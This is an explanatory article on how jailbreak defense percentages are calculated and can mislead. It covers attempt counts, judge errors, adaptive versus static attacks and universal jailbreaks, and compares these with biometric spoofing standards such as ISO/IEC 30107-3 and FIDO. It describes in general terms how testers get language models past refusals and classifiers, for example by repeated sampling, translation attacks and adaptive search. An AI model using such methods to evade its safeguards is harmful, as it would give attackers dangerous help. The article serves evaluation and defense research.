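# What jailbreak defense success rates should report, learning from biometric spoofing standards

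## What a jailbreak defense percentage measures

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer has tried to block, such as instructions for chemical weapons or working code for a cyberattack. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse such requests. People still find ways past the refusals, so developers add further safeguards, and they often sum up a safeguard's strength as the percentage of jailbreak attempts that failed. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

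A jailbreak defense percentage depends on both the safeguard and the attacks the testers happened to use, so the same safeguard can get a different percentage when tested against different attacks.

### The layers that resist a jailbreak

Large developers stack several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. The innermost safeguard is training the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. Developers also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the conversation and flag forbidden content. An input classifier reads what the user sends, while an output classifier reads what the model writes and can cut the answer off. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a system with one of each in its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the system's successor,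 which has a classifier that reads the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless on its own.

Running a strong classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic and OpenAI both run a lighter screen over all traffic and pass only the suspicious part to a slower, better checker. In the outermost layer, the developer reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse and bans the offending accounts. OpenAI also makes its model refuse more readily for accounts it rates as higher risk.

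A jailbreak defense percentage covers only the layers of defense that testers left on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, and warns that they measure only one layer of the defenses. Anthropic's best-known figure, "over 95%" of jailbreak attempts refused, covers the model and its classifiers together. Neither figure includes account bans, which take effect only over time. Comparing OpenAI's 91.5% with Anthropic's "over 95%" therefore doesn't show which company's product is harder to misuse.

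### From a list of requests to one number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lays out the parts of the calculation. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests and applies one or more attacks to each, usually by altering the request in a way that might get past the safeguards. The tester then sends the altered requests to the target system, which is a particular model with particular settings and safeguards. A judge marks each response as a successful jailbreak or a failure. The judge can be a person, a short program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model with a scoring guide. Finally, the tester averages the judge's marks.

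That average is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. The defense success rate is one minus the ASR. "Share of attacks" is looser than it sounds, though. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the usual formula, it counts requests:

ASR = (requests on which at least one attempt succeeded) ÷ (all requests tested)

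Suppose testers try each of 50 harmful requests ten times, and three of the requests succeed once each. By the formula, the ASR is 3 in 50, or 6%, so the defense blocked 94%. If we count attempts instead, the ASR is 3 in 500, or 0.6%, so the defense blocked 99.4%. The result therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed. It also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues got success rates of 96.0% and 2.7% for one class of attack by changing only how they judged it. Some publishers report the number of attempts allowed with the result. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public scoreboard from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a 5.7% chance of a break within one attempt for chemical weapons requests to Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

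Averaging over different attacks loses more information. *TERM* (2026) proposes a new defense, and its headline figure is the unweighted mean of the defense's success rates against seven attacks. A defense that stopped six of the attacks every time and the seventh only 65% of the time would have a mean of 95%, but an attacker who knew this would use the seventh, which succeeds 35% of the time.

The denominator can also change without being noted. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude, and 86% succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. In the 2025 post, Anthropic described this as over 95% of attempts refused, which is a share of all the prompts (100 − 4.4 = 95.6%). In the later post, Anthropic said the classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past the model's training, which is a share of only the prompts that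 succeeded without classifiers ((86 − 4.4) ÷ 86 = 94.9%). The two figures are close because the model alone stopped only 14% of the prompts. If the classifiers had cut the success rate from 10% to 5%, the first method would still give 95%, although the classifiers would have stopped only half of the attacks that the model let through.

A defense percentage also means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because a system that refuses everything has a perfect defense score. Anthropic's first prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The updated version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *TERM* reports the two rates separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*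 (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single safety index, so a reader who sees only the index cannot tell whether a model with a middling score answers too many harmful requests or refuses too many harmless ones.

### Two defenses that both block 95%

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each announce that their safeguard blocked 95% of attacks. Alder collected 400 jailbreak prompts that other people had published, ran each one once against its guarded model, and had a second model judge the replies. Twenty of the prompts succeeded. Birch hired forty specialists, explained to them how its classifiers work, and gave them six weeks to develop attacks, which they revised after seeing what the system refused. They submitted 400 finished attacks, of which twenty succeeded.

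| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | An afternoon of computer time | Forty people for six weeks |
| Expertise | Enough to copy a prompt | Years of breaking safeguards |
| Knowledge of the defense | None | A briefing on the classifiers |
| Access | The public chat window | The chat window, plus the classifiers' verdict on every try |
| Adaptivity | Prompts fixed in advance | Attacks revised after each refusal |
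| Breadth | Twenty unrelated prompts, one request each | One technique behind fifteen of the twenty |
| Harm done | Mostly textbook material | Answers that would help an expert |

The percentage leaves out everything in that table, and the rows don't all favor the same safeguard. Anyone with a search engine can produce Alder's leaks, but they give away little. Birch's leaks took weeks of skilled work and are much worse. Nobody knows how Alder's safeguard would do under Birch's test, and it might do just as well.

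Both scores are also easy to inflate. If Birch's specialists made 40,000 attempts to produce their 400 submissions, Birch can advertise 99.95% by counting every attempt. Alder can reach 97.5% by adding another 400 old prompts that its classifiers already catch.

Anthropic's 2025 work provides a real example of this contrast. Its 10,000 generated prompts resemble Alder's test, although they included attacks designed to get round classifiers. Anthropic also ran a test closer to Birch's on the earlier prototype, inviting outsiders to break the system for rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A week-long public demonstration followed, with eight questions and 339 participants. Four participants got through all eight, and Anthropic judged that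 one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It is accurate to say that 98.8% of participants failed to get through all eight questions, but that percentage doesn't show whether anyone found a universal jailbreak.

### What the missing rows look like in practice

Whether the attacks were static or adaptive probably matters most when reading a published figure. Static attacks are fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks are designed or adjusted against the particular defense being tested. OpenAI reports the two separately for GPT-6 Astra. Its static set consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, so the company says it expects those models to score low. If the 59% and 91.5% in *Path to Astra* come from that set or one like it, part of the gap reflects which models the attacks were written to break. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker that played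 no part in Astra's training, to avoid testing Astra only on attacks it had trained against. In the adaptive test, attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt they are allowed.

A company's own testers can have much more knowledge and access than any outsider. OpenAI's red-teamers, the people and programs that attack a system to test it, could often read the model's private reasoning and the internal policies behind its safeguards. Anthropic's demonstration gave participants a smaller advantage, an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions. A jailbreak found with these advantages is weaker evidence of danger than one found without them, but both count equally in a percentage.

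Developers single out the universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because of its breadth. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal varies from study to study. Anthropic's reward program required detailed answers to all ten questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor system, required eight out of eight, with answers as detailed as an undefended model would give. OpenAI describes success across "many different prohibited requests" without redesigning the attack for each. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold they applied. Even a clear threshold leaves room for judgment. Four people finished Anthropic's demonstration, and the company called one person's technique borderline.

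Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they allow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which reach only material that the company blocks out of caution, from narrow ones that unlock one harmful behavior and universal ones that unlock a whole class. Anthropic wrote it after Amazon researchers found a technique for getting its Fable 5 model to identify software flaws. By Anthropic's account, weaker models on the market could find the same flaws, so the technique gave an attacker nothing new. The company retrained a classifier and reported that it now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one attack, but a headline could easily confuse it with a figure for 10,000 attacks because both take the same form.

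### The comparison with biometric spoofing

Makers of fingerprint readers and face scanners have worked on a similar measurement problem for longer. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, describe the usual system, in which a sensor captures the finger or face, software reduces the image to a compact set of features, and a matcher compares them with those on file. An attacker can present a fake to the sensor, such as a molded finger, a printed photograph or a mask. Engineers call this a presentation attack or, more loosely, spoofing, and build detectors to catch it.

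In both biometric spoofing and jailbreaking, the attacker chooses the input. There is no natural supply of fake fingers or jailbreaks from which to draw a fair sample, so the tester has to make or collect them, and any average over them depends on the tester's choices. Both fields also have genuine users who must still get through. A scanner that rejects every finger would stop all spoofing but be useless. Genuine users can already be hard to match. Jain and colleagues note that dry or wet fingers give poor images and that false rejections rise as a face ages.

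Biometric testers responded by reporting a separate error rate for each kind of fake. Evaluators under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, also graded the effort an attack takes. Both practices need adjusting for language models because jailbreaks are easier to copy and share. Somebody has to make each fake finger and carry it to a sensor, but once one person has worked out a jailbreak, others can paste the text into any number of chat windows with almost no effort.

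There are five proposed solutions to the problem of reporting a single percentage. The first, from Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al., is to keep success rates but measure them under matched conditions, using judges whose errors are known. The second, drawn from the biometric standards, is to report a separate rate for each type of attack. The third, drawn from Common Criteria, is to grade the attacker. The fourth is to test with adaptive attacks and publish what success cost. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of four leading models withstood such attacks, and the other two each broke for under $300. The fifth is to rate the severity of each jailbreak found, rather than the defense. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for this, from informational to critical.

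## The case for keeping success rates and measuring them properly

Chouldechova and colleagues want people to keep using success rates, but they object that people compare rates before settling what each one estimates. They use a drug trial as a parallel. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival among everyone else with the disease. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other. They argue that jailbreak studies often make comparisons of this kind.

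### What a success rate estimates

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, which is a number calculated from a sample, from an estimand, which is the unknown quantity the tester wants to learn. An ASR is an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until somebody specifies what counts as success, on which requests and under what conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts, and for each one the tester has only a stand-in:

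| Part of the threat model | Meaning | The tester's stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | An exact rule for which responses count as harmful, applied without error | The judge |
| Distribution of goals | The whole range of harmful requests that the claim covers, and how common each is | A list of, say, 100 requests |
| Conditions | The constraints, resources and information the attacker works with | The attacks the tester actually ran |

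The threat model and a rule for combining several attempts at the same request together define the estimand, which is the quantity an attack success rate (ASR) is meant to estimate. Two ASRs are worth comparing if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence requires that their estimands be comparable, as when two medical studies both measure three-year survival. Measurement validity requires that each ASR be a sound estimate of its own estimand, so the judge has to follow the success criteria closely and the requests have to be harmful. A bigger sample doesn't help with either requirement, because it reduces only random error.

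A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues makes a comparison that fails on coherence. It reports that their attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded on 89% of requests, while an established rival succeeded on 31%. But the rival got only one answer per request, whereas their attack got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new attack may well be better, but these two success rates aren't enough to establish that.

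A success rate can be invalid because the test requests don't clearly violate the policy they are meant to violate. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. They reported that requests about political activities had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, even though OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and found that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something, so a model that just said yes might count as jailbroken.

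### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose every request in a test has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that a request fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so about 64% of the requests would succeed at least once in 20 tries. Now suppose instead that 5% of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do. After 20 tries, only 5% would have succeeded. A tester who tried each request once would report an ASR of about 5% in both cases.

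In general, if request *i* succeeds with probability p_i on each independent try, then

ASR after N tries = average over all requests of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

A single-try ASR gives the average of these probabilities but not their spread, and the spread decides what happens when the attacker keeps trying:

| How the 5% is spread | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
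| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A tester therefore needs to report success as a curve across several limits on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this too, and add that the same number of attempts can still require different amounts of resources.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that the spread matters in real models too. They sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, trying each one 49 times at each of 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose at settings that made the answers more varied, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

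They then sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests repeatedly, again undisguised, and 83% succeeded within 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and most of the others below 60%. The 83% is a poor guide to current systems, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and some of the requests were harmless. The two studies also used different judges. Still, anyone who presents a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

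Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the far end of the curve from its beginning. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives

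ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − c × N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in tries shrinks the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. With α = 0.3 the factor is about a half, so if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into the exact formula, was off by 12.04 points on average. It fails because it assigns a probability of zero to any request that never succeeded in 100 tries, when the real probability might be one in 500.

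They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries grows. One attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than a rival on a single try but a higher one by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the rival. The number of tries an attacker gets therefore determines which of the two is more dangerous.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such predictions. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, the type of formula above. Earlier work had also found a bend in the curve at very large budgets, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. The beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, which implies that every request will succeed given enough tries, so it cannot describe a model that would never answer some of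 them. It also cannot be fitted to a test with no successes. Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000 worked well on the two models tested, neither of which is recent. That is weak evidence for extrapolating to a million tries, or for applying the fitted numbers to a different attack, model or judge.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can flag a harmless response as a jailbreak (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Call the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches its hit rate, and the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags its false alarm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single tries:

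observed rate = hit rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A tester who knows both error rates can turn this round and recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

In one of their examples, systems A and B both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge's errors alone put the observed rates 14 points apart, at 46% for A and 60% for B. It follows that the judge catches 76% of A's real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, while for B the rates are 90% and 30%. Correcting for these errors gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for B.

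The correction is harder to use at the low rates that developers tend to publish. Suppose the observed ASR is 6%, the hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 4%. The true rate is then 2.3%, but it would be 1.2% if the false alarm rate were 5%, and 4.5% if it were 2%. Somebody would have to check well over a thousand harmless responses by hand to know the false alarm rate to within one percentage point.

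They would also have to do it separately for each model and each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite testers whose judges often misclassified one harmless behavior of Claude 2.1 as compliance, an error that rarely came up with other models. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar behind the gap between their 96.0% and 2.7% success rates for attacks that translate the request into another language. Of the 50 responses they read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts these as successes.

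Repeated attempts make a false alarm on each request much more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate, given 50 responses to each request, would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks even if the model never gave a harmful answer. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A tester who reports success within 50 tries therefore has to check the judge on whole sets of 50 responses as well as on single ones.

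### Rates in current practice

Gray Swan's one-attempt break rates cover 54 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons requests and 2.9% for biological ones, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 6.2% for biological ones. It is clear what these rates estimate, but they correspond only to the "1 try" column of the table above. Astra's 1.4% rate is compatible with very different results after 50 tries. If every chemical request had the same 1.4% chance on each independent try, about half would succeed within 50 tries, but if 1.4% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the figure would still be 1.4%.

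Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break models. In one set of results, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Of the participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. The 26% is probably the more useful figure for someone worried about a single determined user, and the 2.8% for estimating the volume of harmful answers.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives much more detail. The June 2026 study, which was later extended, used language models to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every response that a faster scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a jailbreak when at least four of them agreed. Two kinds of attack, an adaptive search and a one-shot attempt at persuasion, ran at full scale against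 all three models. The attack success rate across both was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newest model, Fable 5.1.

Because Franco kept each judge's verdicts, we can see how much the ranking depends on the four-vote threshold. Fable 5 does best at every threshold. The other two change places:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
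| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The panel could remove false alarms, but it never saw the responses that the scorer had missed. The hit rate is therefore unknown, so nobody can apply the full correction to these figures, and Franco treats them as lower bounds. The study also acknowledges a coherence problem, because the attacks on Fable 5.1 came months later and used a different attacker model. Franco therefore stands by the direction of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but not its size.

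The study also has some evidence about the shape of the curve. The adaptive attack allowed up to three rounds of refinement, and the first round accounted for 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. If all requests had the same small chance of succeeding in every round, each round would have produced about a third of the successes. More than half came in the first, so it looks as if some requests succeed easily and most do not. This pattern is better for the defender than the one in the top row of the earlier table, but three rounds are too few to rule out a slow rise in the success rate over hundreds of tries.

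Published rates also vary when other people try to reproduce them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each one under settings matched as closely as possible to the original paper's. The new rates were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and the average size of the difference was 5.7 points. The 0.26 average also somewhat overstates how closely the rates were reproduced, because the system tried again to improve rebuilt attacks that fell more than 10 points short but had no matching step for attacks that overshot. A five-point gap between two papers' success rates is therefore weak grounds for ranking them.

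### A good measurement still depends on the attacks chosen

A tester could follow all of this advice and still get very different success rates by choosing different attacks. Against Opus 4.8, Franco measured an ASR of 8.52% for the adaptive search and 0.17% for static attacks. The 5.76% above excludes the static attacks. Pooling every attempt in the study gives 1,315 successes in 66,954 attempts, or 2.0%, and 46,956 of those attempts were static. The model and the judges are the same in both calculations. Franco reports the kinds of attack separately, but a company that wanted a lower headline rate could publish the 2.0% without stating anything false.

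The drug trial is a weak parallel because a trial can sample from a population of patients, and jailbreaks have no such natural population. Attackers also switch to whichever techniques work. Artificial Analysis tests whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques", which are the ones developers have had the most time to block.

Chouldechova and colleagues can answer that the choice of attacks belongs in the threat model, as one of its conditions. On their account, 8.52% and 0.17% estimate different quantities, and a pooled figure is meaningful only if the publisher can explain why that mixture of attacks matters. They make a similar point about comparing kinds of harm. If a model complies more often with requests about adult content than with requests about crime, the adult-content requests may simply have been easier. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets of requests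 reflected what people ask a deployed system. They also accept that some red-teaming should not produce a rate, because a tester who finds one serious weakness has already proved that it exists.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks success rates are meaningless, but it gives less help to someone deciding whether to rely on a defense. Logs of real use can show which harmful requests are common, but not what a skilled attacker will try against a safeguard released next month. The threat model also leaves the conditions almost entirely open. Chouldechova and colleagues define them as "constraints, resources, information, and other factors", without a standard list of attack types or a scale for the attacker's skill and time. Two testers could describe their conditions honestly and still be unable to tell whose test was harder.

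## How biometric standards report spoofing

Biometric testers already divide attacks into types and report a result for each. They follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), which covers how to test whether a system can detect presentation attacks (fakes shown to the sensor) and what the test report must contain. The first edition came out in 2017 and the current one in January 2023.

The ISO standard sets no pass mark. A laboratory conforms by planning, running and reporting its test in the required way, so a product can perform very badly in a conforming test. The standard does not cover specific detection methods, detailed countermeasures, overall system security, or attacks that occur anywhere other than the sensor.

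### One error rate for each species

The unit of testing is the attack species, a class of fakes that are made the same way but copy different people. For example, fake fingerprints cast by the same method from the same material form one species, even though each has a different ridge pattern. ISO has testers rate each species separately because error rates can differ greatly between species, and nobody can assemble a representative sample of species to average over.

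Two error rates are mandatory for a test of the detector alone. The first is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, which the tester calculates for each species:

APCER of a species = (fakes of that species that the detector accepts as genuine) ÷ (all presentations of that species)

The second is the bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, which covers genuine users:

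BPCER = (genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks) ÷ (all genuine presentations)

Sometimes a detector doesn't respond to a fake at all. ISO requires separate non-response rates for fakes and for genuine users, and the tester has to define what counts as a non-response, for example no image within five seconds. Jailbreak testers likewise have to decide how to count timeouts and empty replies, and a tester who counts them as refusals without saying so makes the defense look better.

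The standard also has a summary figure. Attack potential is a graded measure of the effort an attack needs. For any chosen level of it,

APCER at that attack potential = the highest APCER among the tested species that need that much effort or less

A figure for low-effort attackers would therefore leave out a species that only an expert could make. Many summaries make the ISO standard sound stricter than it is. It requires an APCER for every species, but it only recommends using the highest APCER as the measure for a given attack potential, and its table of metrics lists that measure as optional.

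### Why the worst species matters

Suppose a tester presents ten species of fake to a scanner, 100 times each. The scanner rejects every attempt with nine of the species but accepts the tenth 40 times. The average error is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, while the worst-species error is 40%. A company could advertise that its scanner blocks 96% of attacks, even though an attacker who knew to use the tenth species would get in 40% of the time.

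The average describes an attacker who picks one of the ten fakes at random. ISO accepts that attackers who know less than the laboratory, or who choose whichever fake is easiest to make, would succeed less often than the highest rate implies. It recommends the highest rate for security decisions because it expects an attacker to use the best fake available to them.

ISO gives an example in which the system with the higher average detection rate is less secure. System 1 detects every fake from nine species and none from a tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of the fakes from each species. System 1 is less secure because an attacker who learns of the tenth species can get in every time. It would be the better choice if something else kept attackers from using that species, such as a guard who would notice it.

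The worst-species rate is also harder to manipulate. If the tester in the first example added ten more species that the scanner always catches, the average error would fall from 4% to 2%, but the worst-species error would stay at 40%. The tester could still lower it by leaving out the species that fools the scanner. Chance tends to raise the worst-species rate. If all ten species had a true error rate of 5%, the highest of the ten measured rates would typically be 8 or 9% with 100 trials each, so the worst-species rate should be reported with its sample size.

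Results from different laboratories are still not interchangeable. ISO warns that another tester may get a higher or lower rate for the same species of fake, because the rate depends heavily on skill in making and presenting the fakes.

### Whether the fake also matches the victim

Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, separates two checks that a biometric system has to make: whether the sample comes from a live person, and whether it matches the stored reference. An attacker has to pass both to unlock somebody else's phone. A fake finger can pass as live skin and still be too distorted to match the victim's print.

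Full-system tests therefore use the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR. This is the share of fakes of one species that the complete system accepts as the victim. Suppose a tester presents 100 fake fingers of one species. The detector classifies 30 as live skin, and 12 of those also match the victim. The APCER is 30% and the IAPAR is 12%.

For a language model, the counterpart of a successful spoof is a response that doesn't refuse the request and is useful to the attacker. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases measures something like the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), so it overcounts successful translation attacks like those Nguyen and colleagues checked.

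It would be best to report both the share of jailbreaks that get past the safeguards and the share that produce useful answers. If 30% get past the safeguards but only 12% produce useful answers, the other 18% failed for some reason other than the defense, perhaps because the model didn't know enough. A more capable model behind the same safeguards might give useful answers to some of those. The useful-answer rate is the better guide to current danger, and the bypass rate gives some indication of what could happen after an upgrade.

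Biometric testers also measure spoofing separately from ordinary mistaken identity. The false accept rate measures how often the system mistakes one person for another when the impostor presents their own face or finger without trying to imitate anyone. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that certifies login technology, warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. The equivalent for a language model is its refusal rate on undisguised harmful requests, which also gives no information about jailbreaks.

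### What laboratories and certifiers require

Because ISO sets no pass mark, laboratories and certifiers have written their own. iBeta, a testing laboratory, sells tests at three levels of difficulty. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls attributing these levels to the standard the industry's most repeated mistake. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) wrongly attributes two levels to ISO that do not appear in the standard's clauses. But it correctly states that no product can be "ISO certified" for spoof detection, because ISO sets no pass mark to certify it against.

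| Test | Species | Limits on each species | Share of fakes the product may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 6 | 8 hours, $30 of materials | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 | 24 hours, $300 of materials | 1% |
| FIDO BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 14 | Set by skill and equipment | 15% |
| FIDO BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 14 | Set by skill and equipment | 7% |
| FIDO remote face verification | 14 | Set by skill and equipment | 7% for each species, 4% over all |

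The iBeta prices, species counts and acceptance limits date from 2022 and apply to tests of the detector alone. The time limits come from iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) and *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026). At both levels, the tester alternates one genuine presentation with three fakes until each species has had 50 genuine presentations and 150 fakes, or time runs out. The people whose faces are copied cooperate fully and supply high-quality images. Level 1 fakes include photographs, paper masks and short videos on a screen. Level 2 adds silicone, latex and resin masks and 3D animation.

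iBeta gives the 1% limit for Level 2 beside a total of 750 presentations and doesn't specify whether it applies to each species or to the whole test. If it applied to the whole, seven successes would pass even if they all came from one mask, which would then have an error rate of 4.7%.

iBeta introduced Level 3 in 2025, at first only for faces. Testers get longer to prepare, and they can use custom-made masks and arrange conditions such as lighting to favor the attack. Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* gives the preparation time as up to seven days for each type of attack, with no fixed limit on cost.

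iBeta's clients cannot choose which attacks the laboratory uses, whereas AI developers usually choose the attacks behind the percentages they publish. According to *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update, a company may retry twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing the test itself. A company that passes the test on its second try still gets a pass, but a reader would want to know that it failed the first time.

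The FIDO Alliance tests the full system, using fakes of 15 people. It uses 14 types of fake, called species. Six are simple, such as photographs, and eight need specialized equipment and more skill. FIDO's 15% limit and iBeta's 0% limit don't show which product is harder to fool, because iBeta's Level 1 has only simple fakes. A 2018 FIDO draft allowed any single species an error rate of almost 50% if most species stayed below 20%. The alliance adopted a 7% limit in 2020 and divided it into the present two tiers in 2021.

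The two limits for remote face verification, where people prove their identity online with a selfie, are the most useful part of the scheme for AI developers. Together they catch both a severe weakness to one species and a general weakness. If a system accepts 40% of attacks from one species and none from the other 13, its overall error with equal trials is 2.9%, which meets the 4% limit, but it fails the limit for each species. A system that accepts 6% of attacks from every species fails the overall limit but meets the limit for each species.

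Google sorts the sensors on Android phones into classes partly by their spoof acceptance rate, a measure much like IAPAR. Class 3, the strongest, allows a rate of up to 7%, and Class 2 allows up to 20%. Class 1 is for weaker sensors, which can unlock the phone but cannot be used by apps to confirm a payment or a login. The rate thus helps determine what a sensor can be used for. A developer could use jailbreak results in the same way, for example by offering a model's riskier abilities only behind safeguards that meet a stricter limit.

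### Fakes made from new materials

Spoof detectors do worse on fakes unlike the ones they were trained on. Chugh and Jain, in *Fingerprint Spoof Detector Generalization* (2020), measured this using fake fingerprints made from 12 materials, testing a leading detector on materials left out of its training. At a setting that rejected 0.2% of live fingers, the detector caught about 75% of the unfamiliar fakes. Adding artificial training images that blended the textures of known materials raised the detection rate to about 92%.

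ISO concludes that a measured rate provides no information about attacks that nobody tested. For new materials, it describes a two-phase method in which the tester first tries many fakes and then concentrates on any that got through. If a fake still falls short of the chosen threshold, the tester should try to improve how it is made or presented before abandoning it. In the strictest version, the threshold is zero, and a fake that succeeds once in each phase counts as a successful attack.

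Certifiers also change the attacks. According to iBeta, four of the 14 FIDO attack species must be tailored to the system under test, so a company can't prepare for all 14 in advance. The FIDO Alliance regularly revises its requirements, and added deepfake videos in 2023. A list of attack species goes out of date as attackers change their methods.

### Attacks that bypass the sensor

The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, which has become more of a problem as people verify their identity through their own phones and computers. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces or alters the biometric data after capture, for instance by feeding the software a fake video in place of the camera's picture. A system that detects every mask presented to the camera can still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

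In November 2024, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification that complements the standards on presentation attacks. It covers how to describe injection attacks, build the tools for them and test a detector. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, reported that its product had passed a test based on the specification at Level 4, or "High", in September 2025.

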